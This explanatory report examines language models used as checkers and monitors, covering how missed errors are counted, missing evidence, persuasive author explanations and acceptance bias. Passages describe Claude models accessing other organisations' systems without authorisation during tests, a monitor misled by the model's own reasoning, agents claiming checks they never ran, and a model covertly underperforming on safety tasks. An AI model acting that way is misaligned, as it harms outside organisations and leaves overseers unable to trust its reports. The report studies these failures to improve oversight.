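# Language models as verifiers: why automated checks miss errors and which designs catch them

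## What an automated check does and how its mistakes are counted

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies and researchers first used language models to write answers, summaries and code. They now also use them to judge finished work, a growing share of which comes from other models. This report calls the model, program or person that judges the work the checker, and the model that produced it the author model. Researchers also call the checker a verifier, judge, grader or monitor, and the author model a generator or solver. Checkers make mistakes too, and the errors they let through matter most because people tend to rely on work that has passed a check.

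### How a model checks, and where people use it

The checker receives a task and a piece of work to check, such as a mathematics problem with a proposed solution or a bug report with the code meant to fix it. It usually writes out some reasoning, then gives a verdict of accept or reject. Zhou, Xu and colleagues call a model that works this way a generative verifier in *Variation in Verification* (2025). They gave 15 models problems with proposed solutions but no answer key, and each model wrote a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning in words) followed by "Correct" or "Incorrect". The model generates that last word in the same way as all the others, so the reasoning it has just written influences the verdict.

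Sometimes the model returns no verdict, for instance because it reaches its length limit while still reasoning. Zhou and colleagues counted such a case as half an acceptance. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) discarded those outputs in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study of 37 models with a similar set-up. Anyone who uses a checker in practice also has to decide how to treat missing verdicts, and a system that counts them as passes will accept answers the checker never judged.

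Some checkers are ordinary programs rather than language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also covers programs that compare a final answer with a reference answer (one known to be correct) and programs that run the work, such as test suites that execute code. The method below for counting mistakes applies to all of them, since each one ultimately accepts or rejects.

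Gupta and Joshi study grading during training. The author model writes several answers to a question, the checker marks each one, and the training procedure makes answers like the accepted ones more likely, so mistakenly accepting an answer reinforces the error. Checkers are also used to monitor agents, which are models that use tools to run commands or send messages. A second model reads the agent's log or next planned action and either approves it or flags it.

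The best figures on how common the practice has become are for code review. Programmers propose changes to shared code by opening a pull request, which colleagues inspect before the change goes in. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software development, AI agents drafted some 110 million pull requests in September 2026. That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. AI is also doing more of the reviewing. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, a company post from March 2026, reports that the company's AI reviewer already did more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers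 at one large software company that summer. It found that 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for reviewing themselves. The company encourages its staff to experiment with AI, so the rates at other firms are probably lower.

Often the same system writes the work and checks it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools. In the survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is added to the codebase, so for now the automated check is mostly an addition to human review. There is less evidence outside software. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check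 AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes research by the firm GWI on business leaders in the United Kingdom, some of whom use one AI to fact-check another. Of all the leaders surveyed, 56% had relied on an AI's output for an important decision and later learned that the output was incorrect or misleading.

### Two kinds of mistake

An automated checker accepts or rejects each piece of work. Accepting wrong work is a missed error, and rejecting correct work is a false alarm. Two rates with different denominators describe how often errors get through. The catch rate is the share of wrong items that the checker rejects. The escape rate is the share of accepted items that are wrong, so it measures the error rate in the work that people go on to use.

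"False positive" has two opposite meanings in research on automated checks. Researchers who study verifiers treat acceptance as the positive result, so for Lu and colleagues, and for Gupta and Joshi, a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepted. People who build monitors treat the flag as the positive result, so for them a false positive is a harmless action that the monitor flagged. A reader who applies the monitoring definition to a verifier's "2% false positive rate" will think the verifier rarely raises false alarms, when the figure means that it rarely accepts wrong answers. Calling the two mistakes "missed errors" and "false alarms" avoids this confusion.

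| Plain term | Where acceptance counts as "positive" (verifiers) | Where a flag counts as "positive" (monitors) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed error | False positive | False negative |
| False alarm | False negative | False positive |
| Catch rate | True negative rate | True positive rate, or recall |
| Escape rate | One minus precision | False omission rate |

All of these counts assume that somebody knows which work is wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that what counts as wrong is partly the designer's choice. If the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a right final answer, then a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a missed error. The answer key can also be wrong, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming tasks, have wrong reference solutions.

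### From catch rate to escape rate

Let *e* be the share of work that is wrong before the check, *c* the catch rate, and *s* the share of correct work that the checker accepts. Of all the items, a share *e*(1 − *c*) is wrong and gets accepted anyway, and a share (1 − *e*)*s* is correct and gets accepted. The escape rate is the wrong part of the accepted pile divided by the whole pile:

escape rate = *e*(1 − *c*) / ( *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s* )

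Suppose a checker that catches 80% of errors and accepts 95% of correct work is given 10,000 items, of which 10% are wrong. It rejects 800 of the 1,000 wrong items and accepts the other 200. Of the 9,000 correct items, it accepts 8,550 and rejects 450. The accepted pile holds 8,750 items, 200 of them wrong, for an escape rate of 2.3%. The rejected pile holds 1,250 items, 36% of them correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found a similar proportion. Of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and most of those had been rejected because the checker mishandled language, formatting or notation.

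The same relation can be written in odds. The odds that an accepted item is wrong equal the odds before the check multiplied by (1 − *c*)/*s*. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the multiplier is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so the check cuts the odds of an error to about a fifth. The multiplier depends mostly on the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% halves the missed errors to 100 and lowers the escape rate to 1.2%. Lowering *s* from 95% to 85% raises the escape rate only from 2.3% to 2.5%, but it triples the number of false alarms that someone has to handle, to 1,350.

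The escape rate depends just as much on the quality of the incoming work. With the same checker, it is 0.2% if 1% of the work is wrong, 8.3% if 30% is wrong, and 17.4% if half is wrong. A checker's escape rate therefore applies only to a given stream of work. The catch rate may also change when the stream does, since Zhou and colleagues found the errors of stronger author models harder to detect.

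A catch rate of 80% looks generous for code review. *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report on GitHub's redesigned AI reviewer, gives the reviewer's catch rate for critical bugs as 61.3%, or 66.2% with a mixture of models. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found far lower rates in March 2026. Eight leading models detected between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had flagged, when the models saw only the changed lines. The two measurements differ because a human reviewer's comment may concern a matter of design or taste that a model has no reason to raise, whereas a critical bug is a plain fault. The escape rate also depends on *e* and *s*. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, a catch rate of 66.2% lets 338 errors through and gives an escape rate of 3.8%. A catch rate of 15% gives an escape rate of 9.0%, only slightly better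 than the 10% with no check.

### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues proposed measuring what a check adds by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the author model's accuracy before checking. In the worked example, 97.7% of accepted answers are correct and the author model was right 90% of the time, so the gain is about 7.7 percentage points. No checker could add more than 10 points here, because only 10% of the author model's answers are wrong.

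The measure comes from a procedure called rejection sampling, in which the author model keeps producing new answers to a problem until the checker accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the final answers would settle at the share of accepted answers that are correct. Lu and colleagues paired each of 12 models as author with each of the 12 as checker, allowed up to ten attempts per problem, and found that the predicted gain tracked the measured one, more closely at ten attempts than at three. A team can therefore estimate the benefit of the full procedure from one round of checking on problems with known answers.

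A little algebra shows what the gain depends on:

verifier gain = *e*(1 − *e*)(*c* + *s* − 1) / (share of all items accepted)

For the example this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.75 / 0.875, which again gives 7.7 points. The important factor is *c* + *s* − 1, the difference between the rate at which the checker accepts correct work and the rate at which it accepts wrong work. A checker that accepts 95% of everything, right or wrong, has a difference of zero and does not improve accuracy. If it accepts wrong work more readily than correct work, the gain is negative, and the accepted work is less accurate than the unchecked work. Gupta and Joshi find that the same quantity scales the strength of the learning signal in training.

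Real checkers in their survey have widely different error rates. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In the same study, a program that applied fixed rules to the final answer accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. In another study, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The table applies these rates to the same imaginary batch of 10,000 items with 1,000 errors.

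| Checker | Missed errors | False alarms | Escape rate | Verifier gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 200 | 450 | 2.3% | 7.7 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 336 | 1,458 | 4.3% | 5.7 |
| Fixed rules on MATH-500 | 0 | 936 | 0% | 10.0 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 20 | 3,528 | 0.4% | 9.6 |

The rows can't be ranked directly against each other. Fixed rules need a reference answer, which most real work lacks, and the wrong answers in the AceMath test were artificial corruptions, possibly easier to spot than natural mistakes. AceMath's high gain also doesn't reflect that it rejects well over a third of the good work. That loss is tolerable when a new answer costs a fraction of a cent, but much less so when each item took someone a week of research.

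### Why overall accuracy misleads

The most familiar score for a checker is its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. When errors are rare, accuracy is a very poor measure of missed errors. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 items are wrong. A checker that accepts everything is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy is 99% even though it misses all 100 errors. The checker from the worked example catches 80 of them but also raises 495 false alarms, so its accuracy is 94.9%, lower than that of the checker that catches none.

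Zhou and colleagues instead use balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct work accepted. The do-nothing checker scores 50% and the working one 87.5%, which ranks them correctly. But checkers with similar balanced accuracy can miss very different numbers of errors. The language model in the table above scores 75% and AceMath-7B-RM scores 79%, yet the language model misses almost seventeen times as many errors, so the two rates are worth reporting separately.

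Lu and colleagues found that verifier accuracy can be misleading in real models. Models that were better at solving problems generally had higher verifier accuracy. But when they checked their own answers, they also accepted a larger share of the wrong ones, and the gain from checking stayed small. The likely reason is that a model makes some of the same mistakes when it checks an answer as when it writes one.

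### Why a missed error is silent

When a checker raises a false alarm, someone looks at the flagged problem and can report that it is baseless, but a missed error produces the same output as a correct pass. GitHub's post reports that its AI reviewer makes no comment in 29% of reviews. Some of those changes were presumably clean and others had faults the reviewer missed, but a developer who gets no comments cannot tell whether the change is clean.

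The data a company collects about its checker has the same asymmetry. GitHub tracks whether developers give a comment a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and whether they resolve the flagged issue before merging. Both signals depend on the reviewer having made a comment, so they can reveal false alarms but not missed bugs. GitHub also tests the reviewer on known code issues, which can measure the catch rate. A team that tuned its checker on user complaints alone would have good reason to make it flag fewer issues, and couldn't tell which bugs it had stopped catching.

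Missed errors may surface later as faults in use. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but introduced a new fault in how people view their mail. The team realised this only after adding the change to the code base. Few organisations count such cases. In a survey reported by Kerner, 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that get past review. Without such a count, or a trial with deliberately planted errors, *c* and the escape rate are unknown.

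### The intuition that checking is easier than doing

People trust these checks even though the misses are invisible, largely because of an old intuition that it is easier to check a piece of work than to produce it. Zhou and colleagues call this "verification asymmetry", and factorisation is one of their examples. The obvious way to find the two prime factors of 8,051 is to try the primes in turn, which fails 22 times before reaching 83. Checking the proposed answer 83 × 97 takes a single multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search becomes enormously harder, while the multiplication remains easy for any computer.

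The factoring example is persuasive because of two features that have little to do with who does the checking. Multiplying the factors settles whether their product is right, with no room for judgement, and the checker doesn't need to know how the author found them. By contrast, no single operation confirms that a proposed change to a mail program is right, and the reviewer has to know how the rest of the program behaves to see what the change will break. Experiments are needed to determine how far the intuition holds for a language model reading code or an argument.

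## What the checker is shown: missing evidence and persuasive explanations

Language models often have to check work without all the evidence they need. For example, an agent's log may end with a message that the agent saved a file, but the checker can't confirm this without looking at the disk. The input also tends to include the author model's own account of the work, which can convince the checker of something false. Both problems can cause a wrong verdict even when the checker reasons well.

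### Evidence outside the text

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the usual arrangement as a function:

verdict = *J*(*x*, *C*)

Here *x* is the work and *C* is whatever material comes with it, such as grading criteria or a partial log. The verdict can depend only on *x*, *C* and what the model remembers from training. You et al. describe two kinds of gap. The decisive fact may be the state of a system, such as the contents of a database or the result of running a program, or it may be a fact about the world that the checker doesn't know, such as whether a stated drug dose matches current prescribing information. In either case, the checker still returns a verdict, which it has to base on prior knowledge and how plausible the text looks. This can also cause false alarms when a valid approach is new to the checker.

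One remedy is to let the checker fetch evidence before it decides. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VeriCUA* on agents that operate phones and desktop computers through the screen. After an agent finished, their system looked over the machine, listed the task's requirements, and inspected files, databases and screens to check whether each one was met. They compared it with a checker that used the same underlying model but judged a supplied set of observations in a single step. Each benchmark's official program provided the correct verdicts.

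| Test environment | Wrong runs accepted, fixed evidence | Wrong runs accepted, VeriCUA | Escape rate, fixed evidence | Escape rate, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 20.7% | 9.4% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 31.8% | 19.7% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 57.1% | 22.6% | 70% |

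VeriCUA accepted at most half as many wrong runs. It abstained on 18% to 30% of runs, and the researchers counted those as rejections.

VeriCUA's reduction in missed errors probably comes more from its option to abstain and its rules of evidence than from its access to files. On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a version that could only look at the screen. Reading stored files and databases let VeriCUA decide more cases and accept more of the correct runs, but it missed just as many errors as the screen-only version. VeriCUA's rules of evidence separate "attested" evidence, such as a file the checker has read or a screen that shows the result of an action, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's message that the task is complete. Asserted evidence can point the checker to something worth inspecting, but it can't confirm a requirement by itself. VeriCUA rejected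 about 80% of false reports of completion.

Other tests found smaller benefits. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 516 recorded runs of search, database and office tasks. Checkers with tools scored on average 0.13 higher than text-only checkers on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a checker accepts wrong runs or rejects correct ones, but they still reached only 0.72. To save money, the researchers gave tools to only two models, GPT-5 mini at a low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2, both well behind current ones. A study by You and colleagues compared tool-using checkers with reasoning models on three collections of ready-made answer pairs and found no consistent advantage for the tools. In those collections, much of what the checker needs is already in the text, so it has less to look up.

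Extra material can even make a check worse if it has gaps. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models notice that an answer cites an outdated document, using internet technical standards, which are regularly replaced by newer ones. The checker saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new standard, but no sentence announcing the replacement. In some trials it also saw a line from an official-looking record of replacements, half of whose entries the researchers had deleted. For the 24 outdated citations with a deleted entry, the line described the old standard as "in force".

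All four models caught fewer outdated citations with the incomplete record than without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 23 catches out of 24 to 1, GPT-5.5 from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the small open model Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. In most of the misses, the checker raised no objection. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Warning the checker that the record was incomplete, or labelling the line an unverified note, restored most of the lost catches for every model but Gemma, but also brought back false alarms. When the record was correct, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup in the record would do the same. A team that gives its checker a database should therefore say how complete it is and test the checker on cases missing from the database.

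### Checks that nobody carried out

Sometimes the checker has no evidence and produces a review anyway. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI Reviews That Read Nothing*, describes a case from his own engineering work. Before he updates a piece of software, a model reads the release notes and returns one of three verdicts: safe to apply, needs attention, or do not apply unattended. A script guessed the location of the notes from the software package's name. In September 2026 Mikhalev checked 100 packages, and for 34 of them the script pointed to a repository that did not exist.

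The model had already reviewed some of these. On 10 September, a single release of Dify, which comes as four packages, led to four reviews. All four gave the verdict "needs attention", and none contained any information about the update. The last section of each review disclosed that the model could not retrieve the release notes, but a busy reader looks at the verdict on the first line. The verdicts happened to be cautious, so these reviews did not approve a bad update, but they gave no reason to trust or distrust this one. Mikhalev's solution was a small program that checks whether the repository exists and contains the installed version. If GitHub does not respond, the program reports that there is no result, so that a network failure is not mistaken for a finding.

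The author model, too, may report checks that it never made. To look for this in agents' logs, researchers first have to define a check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts an action as a check only if it happens after the work exists and obtains outside evidence about at least one requirement of the task. Running a test or opening the finished file counts, but writing "looks correct" doesn't. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) is stricter. It records an "Unverified Claim" when an agent declares the task done after checking only its syntax or that the file exists. The two studies could therefore classify the same log differently.

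The remedy is to trace each claim to the action behind it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs the auditor to find the tool call that would support the claim, confirm that it returned relevant data, and count the sources the agent opened, because cross-referencing requires more than one. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built this approach into a checker called SAURON, which investigates both the log and the final state of the system and relies on a claim only after validating it against its source. They compared its verdicts with human labels on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. SAURON had the highest F1 of five checkers with each of the eight underlying models tested.

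### Omissions

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they leave no false sentence for the checker to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured the difference on medical notes like those AI "scribes" write from consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error, which was either a missing fact or an added or altered statement. The checkers could read the transcript of the consultation.

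Eight versions of the checker scored the flawed note below its error-free version in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%. The results were worse when the checker had no error-free version for comparison, as in a clinic. Telling it to look for missing information made it flag more notes, including many of the error-free ones.

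Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look up. They got better results when the checker first listed the facts that the transcript establishes, then looked for each one in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Average of eight scores for accuracy and completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% |
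| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure within a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the single-prompt version misses 63% of omissions. If 30% of incoming notes had an omission, so would about 22% of the accepted notes. Both fact-listing methods miss an omission when the lost fact appears elsewhere in the note, as when the examination section no longer records a finding that the diagnosis still mentions. How many omissions a checker misses also depends partly on the model and its settings. The checkers in the first two rows ran without extended reasoning. A model from another company, which always reasons before answering, caught about a fifth of omissions with one of the same prompts and flagged fewer than 4% of clean notes.

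The problem also occurs outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models' scores fell by 56.9% on average when they had to spot deleted passages instead of inserted ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to review lists of acceptable answers. The models added about 1.1 items per list even when the list was complete, and when two items were missing, they found them only 10% to 15% of the time. A larger model added items more readily but was no better at finding the right ones. A checker that often reports omissions may therefore still be bad at identifying them.

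### The author's explanation

The checker usually reads an explanation along with the answer. The explanation can help by supplying a step the checker would not have worked out, but it can also make a wrong answer look well reasoned. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested which effect is stronger. They asked 19 students and three small language models to judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems, sometimes from the answer alone and sometimes with the author model's working.

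| Who judged | Accuracy from the answer alone | Accuracy with the author's working |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models, after brief reasoning of their own | 85.0% | 90.8% |

Seeing the working did not help the students, who could already judge most of the answers. It seems to have helped the models a lot when they had to answer at once. But the researchers had picked problems on which immediate verdicts were right about half the time, so the low starting accuracy partly reflects that choice. The models also did just as well with the answer alone if they could reason briefly before judging it. For these models, reading the author's reasoning roughly substituted for doing their own, which is risky when the author's reasoning is wrong.

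Zhu and colleagues then looked at author models of different strengths. The most accurate ones tended to write explanations that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the loss came mostly from the wrong answers. Training a model to write responses that people prefer had a similar effect. For one small model, they looked at wrong arithmetic answers that checkers had accepted when shown only the answer. Seeing the explanation led checkers to reject 71.7% of these before the training, but only 60.2% after it. Restyling the explanations, or adding words that expressed the right degree of confidence, did not solve the problem. Bringing in new information did help, either by comparing the solution with other attempts at the same problem or by adding the results of a fact check. Superficial wording can also sway some judges.

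Giving a checker the correct answer can have the same effect as giving it a persuasive explanation. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find reasoning errors in 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error on the way. Telling the checkers the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. They caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, but 8 points fewer of those with right answers and flawed reasoning, a drop small enough to be chance. The prompt had warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. Knowing the answer made the checkers better at comparing answers, but there was no sign that it helped them check the arguments.

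The researchers then told the checkers that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The checkers' flag rate was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a checker had earlier identified the exact faulty step without being given an answer, but the same checker passed the solution in 98 of them when told the wrong answer was correct. Stronger models were no safer; the flag rate of Claude Fable 5, the best checker without an answer, fell from 83.3% to 19.2%.

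A wrong reference answer could also make checkers flag sound solutions. When the researchers paired sound solutions with wrong reference answers, the flag rate rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new flags the checkers objected to a particular step in the middle of the reasoning. A specific objection is therefore weak evidence that the checker has found a real fault. Wrong reference answers are common enough for this to matter in practice. Yeadon and colleagues found incorrect or physically defective ones in 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

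Their result for right answers with flawed reasoning is less certain because it rests on 24 solutions, and the error undermined the argument for the final answer in only two of them. However, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that flawed reasoning behind right answers is common in mathematics, and more so on harder problems.

### Anthropic's search for incidents

Missing evidence and a persuasive account both hampered an investigation by the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026),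 the company had monitored some high-risk tests but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July. To save time, it had used AI agents to search for these transcripts, and they missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that was due to investigate. They scanned the missing set and found a fourth incident, from January. A better checker would not have caught this incident in the first scan, because the scan did not include those transcripts.

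Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but four cases are a small test of how reliably the scan catches incidents. A scan with an independent 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan.

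Anthropic also tested whether a monitor it runs on stored transcripts would have caught the first three incidents. On the transcript of Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

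The transcript already contained evidence against the model's account. Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic's investigators also gave the model's account too much weight at first. In July they reported that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but they later wrote that they should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements.

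The monitor would probably have missed the incident involving a second model, an internal research model, if the reasoning had been removed. That reasoning eventually identified the system as real and described the harm the model had caused. The monitor flagged those passages but not the instructions, tool calls or results, perhaps because they did not clearly show that anything harmful had happened. With Claude Opus 4.7, whose reasoning openly described the target as real, the monitor caught about half the actions during the incident.

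These comparisons come from one transcript per model, and a higher flag rate on harmful actions does not show how many harmless ones the monitor would flag without the reasoning. Still, they rule out always showing the reasoning or always hiding it. Monitors can also miss work that is worse than it should be. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

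### Evidence first, explanation second

A checker can use the author's explanation without depending on it by first judging the evidence alone and recording a verdict. It then reads the explanation and decides whether to revise the verdict. The experiments above tested parts of this procedure, but none tested all of it.

The first reading should begin with a list of what the work must do or contain, taken from the task and its sources. VeriCUA begins this way, and such a list also helped Fox and colleagues' checkers find omissions. The checker then looks for evidence on each item. If it can't obtain any, the item stays unresolved, and the work does not pass until someone settles the item.

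What to withhold from the checker depends on the task. A checker can judge a code change from the request, the changed files and the results of running them, without the author's explanation of why the change is correct. In a mathematical proof, the reasoning is the work being checked, so the checker has to read it, but it can do so without seeing a reference answer or the author's assurance that the result is right.

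Yeadon and colleagues tested something close to the second reading. Their checkers gave a verdict without the correct answer, then saw the answer and could revise. After seeing it, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed. They also named the exact faulty step in 41.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% when they never saw it. But seeing the answer also led them to withdraw some correct objections to solutions that had reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. A sensible rule is that the checker may add objections freely on the second reading, but may drop an earlier one only if it can point to evidence that resolves it. This rule is partly an extrapolation, because the study showed checkers the correct answer, which is more trustworthy than an author's explanation.

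The checker should also record which versions of which files and sources it examined, what it found, and what it could not obtain. The record should include both verdicts, so that a reader can see what the explanation changed. Sanayei and colleagues attach such a "receipt" to every verdict. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) issues a certificate that lists the checks, the origin of the evidence and any unresolved points, and that another person can replay. On 445 recorded runs of command-line tasks, its verdicts matched the official results more often than those of the best score-based checker in the comparison.

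Ordinary software should record which checks were made, because a model can claim a check it never made. VeriCUA's software logs every inspection and rejects any finding that cites an inspection that didn't happen. A scan of many transcripts also needs a list of the transcripts it covered, which staff can compare with a list of all the transcripts that exist. That comparison could have exposed the gap in Anthropic's first scan before August. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. You et al. warn that a checker may investigate the wrong claim or misinterpret a tool's result and still give a verdict that looks well supported.

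## Why a model accepts errors it has the evidence to find

A mathematical proof usually contains everything a checker needs to judge it, as do many short programs and worked answers. Models still accept many that are wrong. They lean towards accepting work, overlook small faults in otherwise sound work, and make their own mistakes when they re-solve the problem for comparison.

### A lean towards acceptance

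The clearest figures for recent models come from proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs that models had written for university-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training marked each proof as valid or invalid and, if it was invalid, located the error that broke the argument. The researchers then asked leading models of mid-2026 to do the same, and measured how well each model could write proofs.

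| Checker | Catch rate | Catch rate, counting only correct explanations | False alarms (share of valid proofs rejected) | Score for writing undergraduate proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% | 46.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% | 59.0 |

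Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs and 62% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught nearly twice as many errors but rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs. Part of the gap is due to GPT-5.5 being stricter, which a different instruction might change. But GPT-5.5 is also better at distinguishing valid from invalid proofs, since its acceptance rates for the two differ by 52 points, compared with 34 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's explanation was wrong or incomplete for about a quarter of the errors it caught, so someone repairing the proof might start in the wrong place.

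Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller checker's verdict had varied between runs, so these catch rates are probably lower than they would be on an ordinary set of proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) used proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had graded. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 87.7% on those proofs, compared with 71.5% on Kong and colleagues' proofs.

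Models leaned even more towards accepting errors in a test on programming. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had models judge feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Their catch rate was below 25% and their false-alarm rate below 4%. The models are now old and the task only resembles code review, but the catch rate is similar to the 15% to 31% that Kumar measured on real pull requests.

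Error detection is harder to score on scientific papers, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in them. FrontierMath, a set of 350 very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, gives a rough indication for expert-written research material. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and a human review then found errors in 42%. Even if all its flags were right, the first review caught at most about four-fifths of the faulty problems. The two reviews may have counted different kinds of error, and the figures don't include a false-alarm rate.

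Some checkers are biased toward rejecting work, and others show little bias either way. *AgentSynth* (2025) tested a checker for computer-using agents by altering the final states of finished tasks. The checker accepted 12% of the states that narrowly failed the task and 94% of those with harmless changes. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a model that judged proofs of research-level lemmas tended to reject them for imprecisions that a human would ignore. A team therefore can't assume which way its own checker is biased.

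### Small errors in otherwise sound work

A proof can be valid except for one false claim in the middle. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that every later step may follow correctly from that claim, so nothing on the surface looks wrong. A checker that reads for coherence can therefore miss the error.

Naik and colleagues read the reasoning of checkers that had passed flawed proofs and found two common patterns. In the first, the checker copied the faulty step into its own reasoning and declared it valid. When one proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, the checker repeated the combination without examining it. In the second, the checker repaired the proof. When an argument left out some cases, the checker supplied the missing justification and passed the proof as if its author had included it. Both patterns occurred in all the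 models the researchers tested, large and small. The second pattern may persist as models improve, because a model that is better at mathematics can fill more gaps.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports the same weakness outside proofs. In multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems, the models tested failed to detect local errors in nearly correct solutions.

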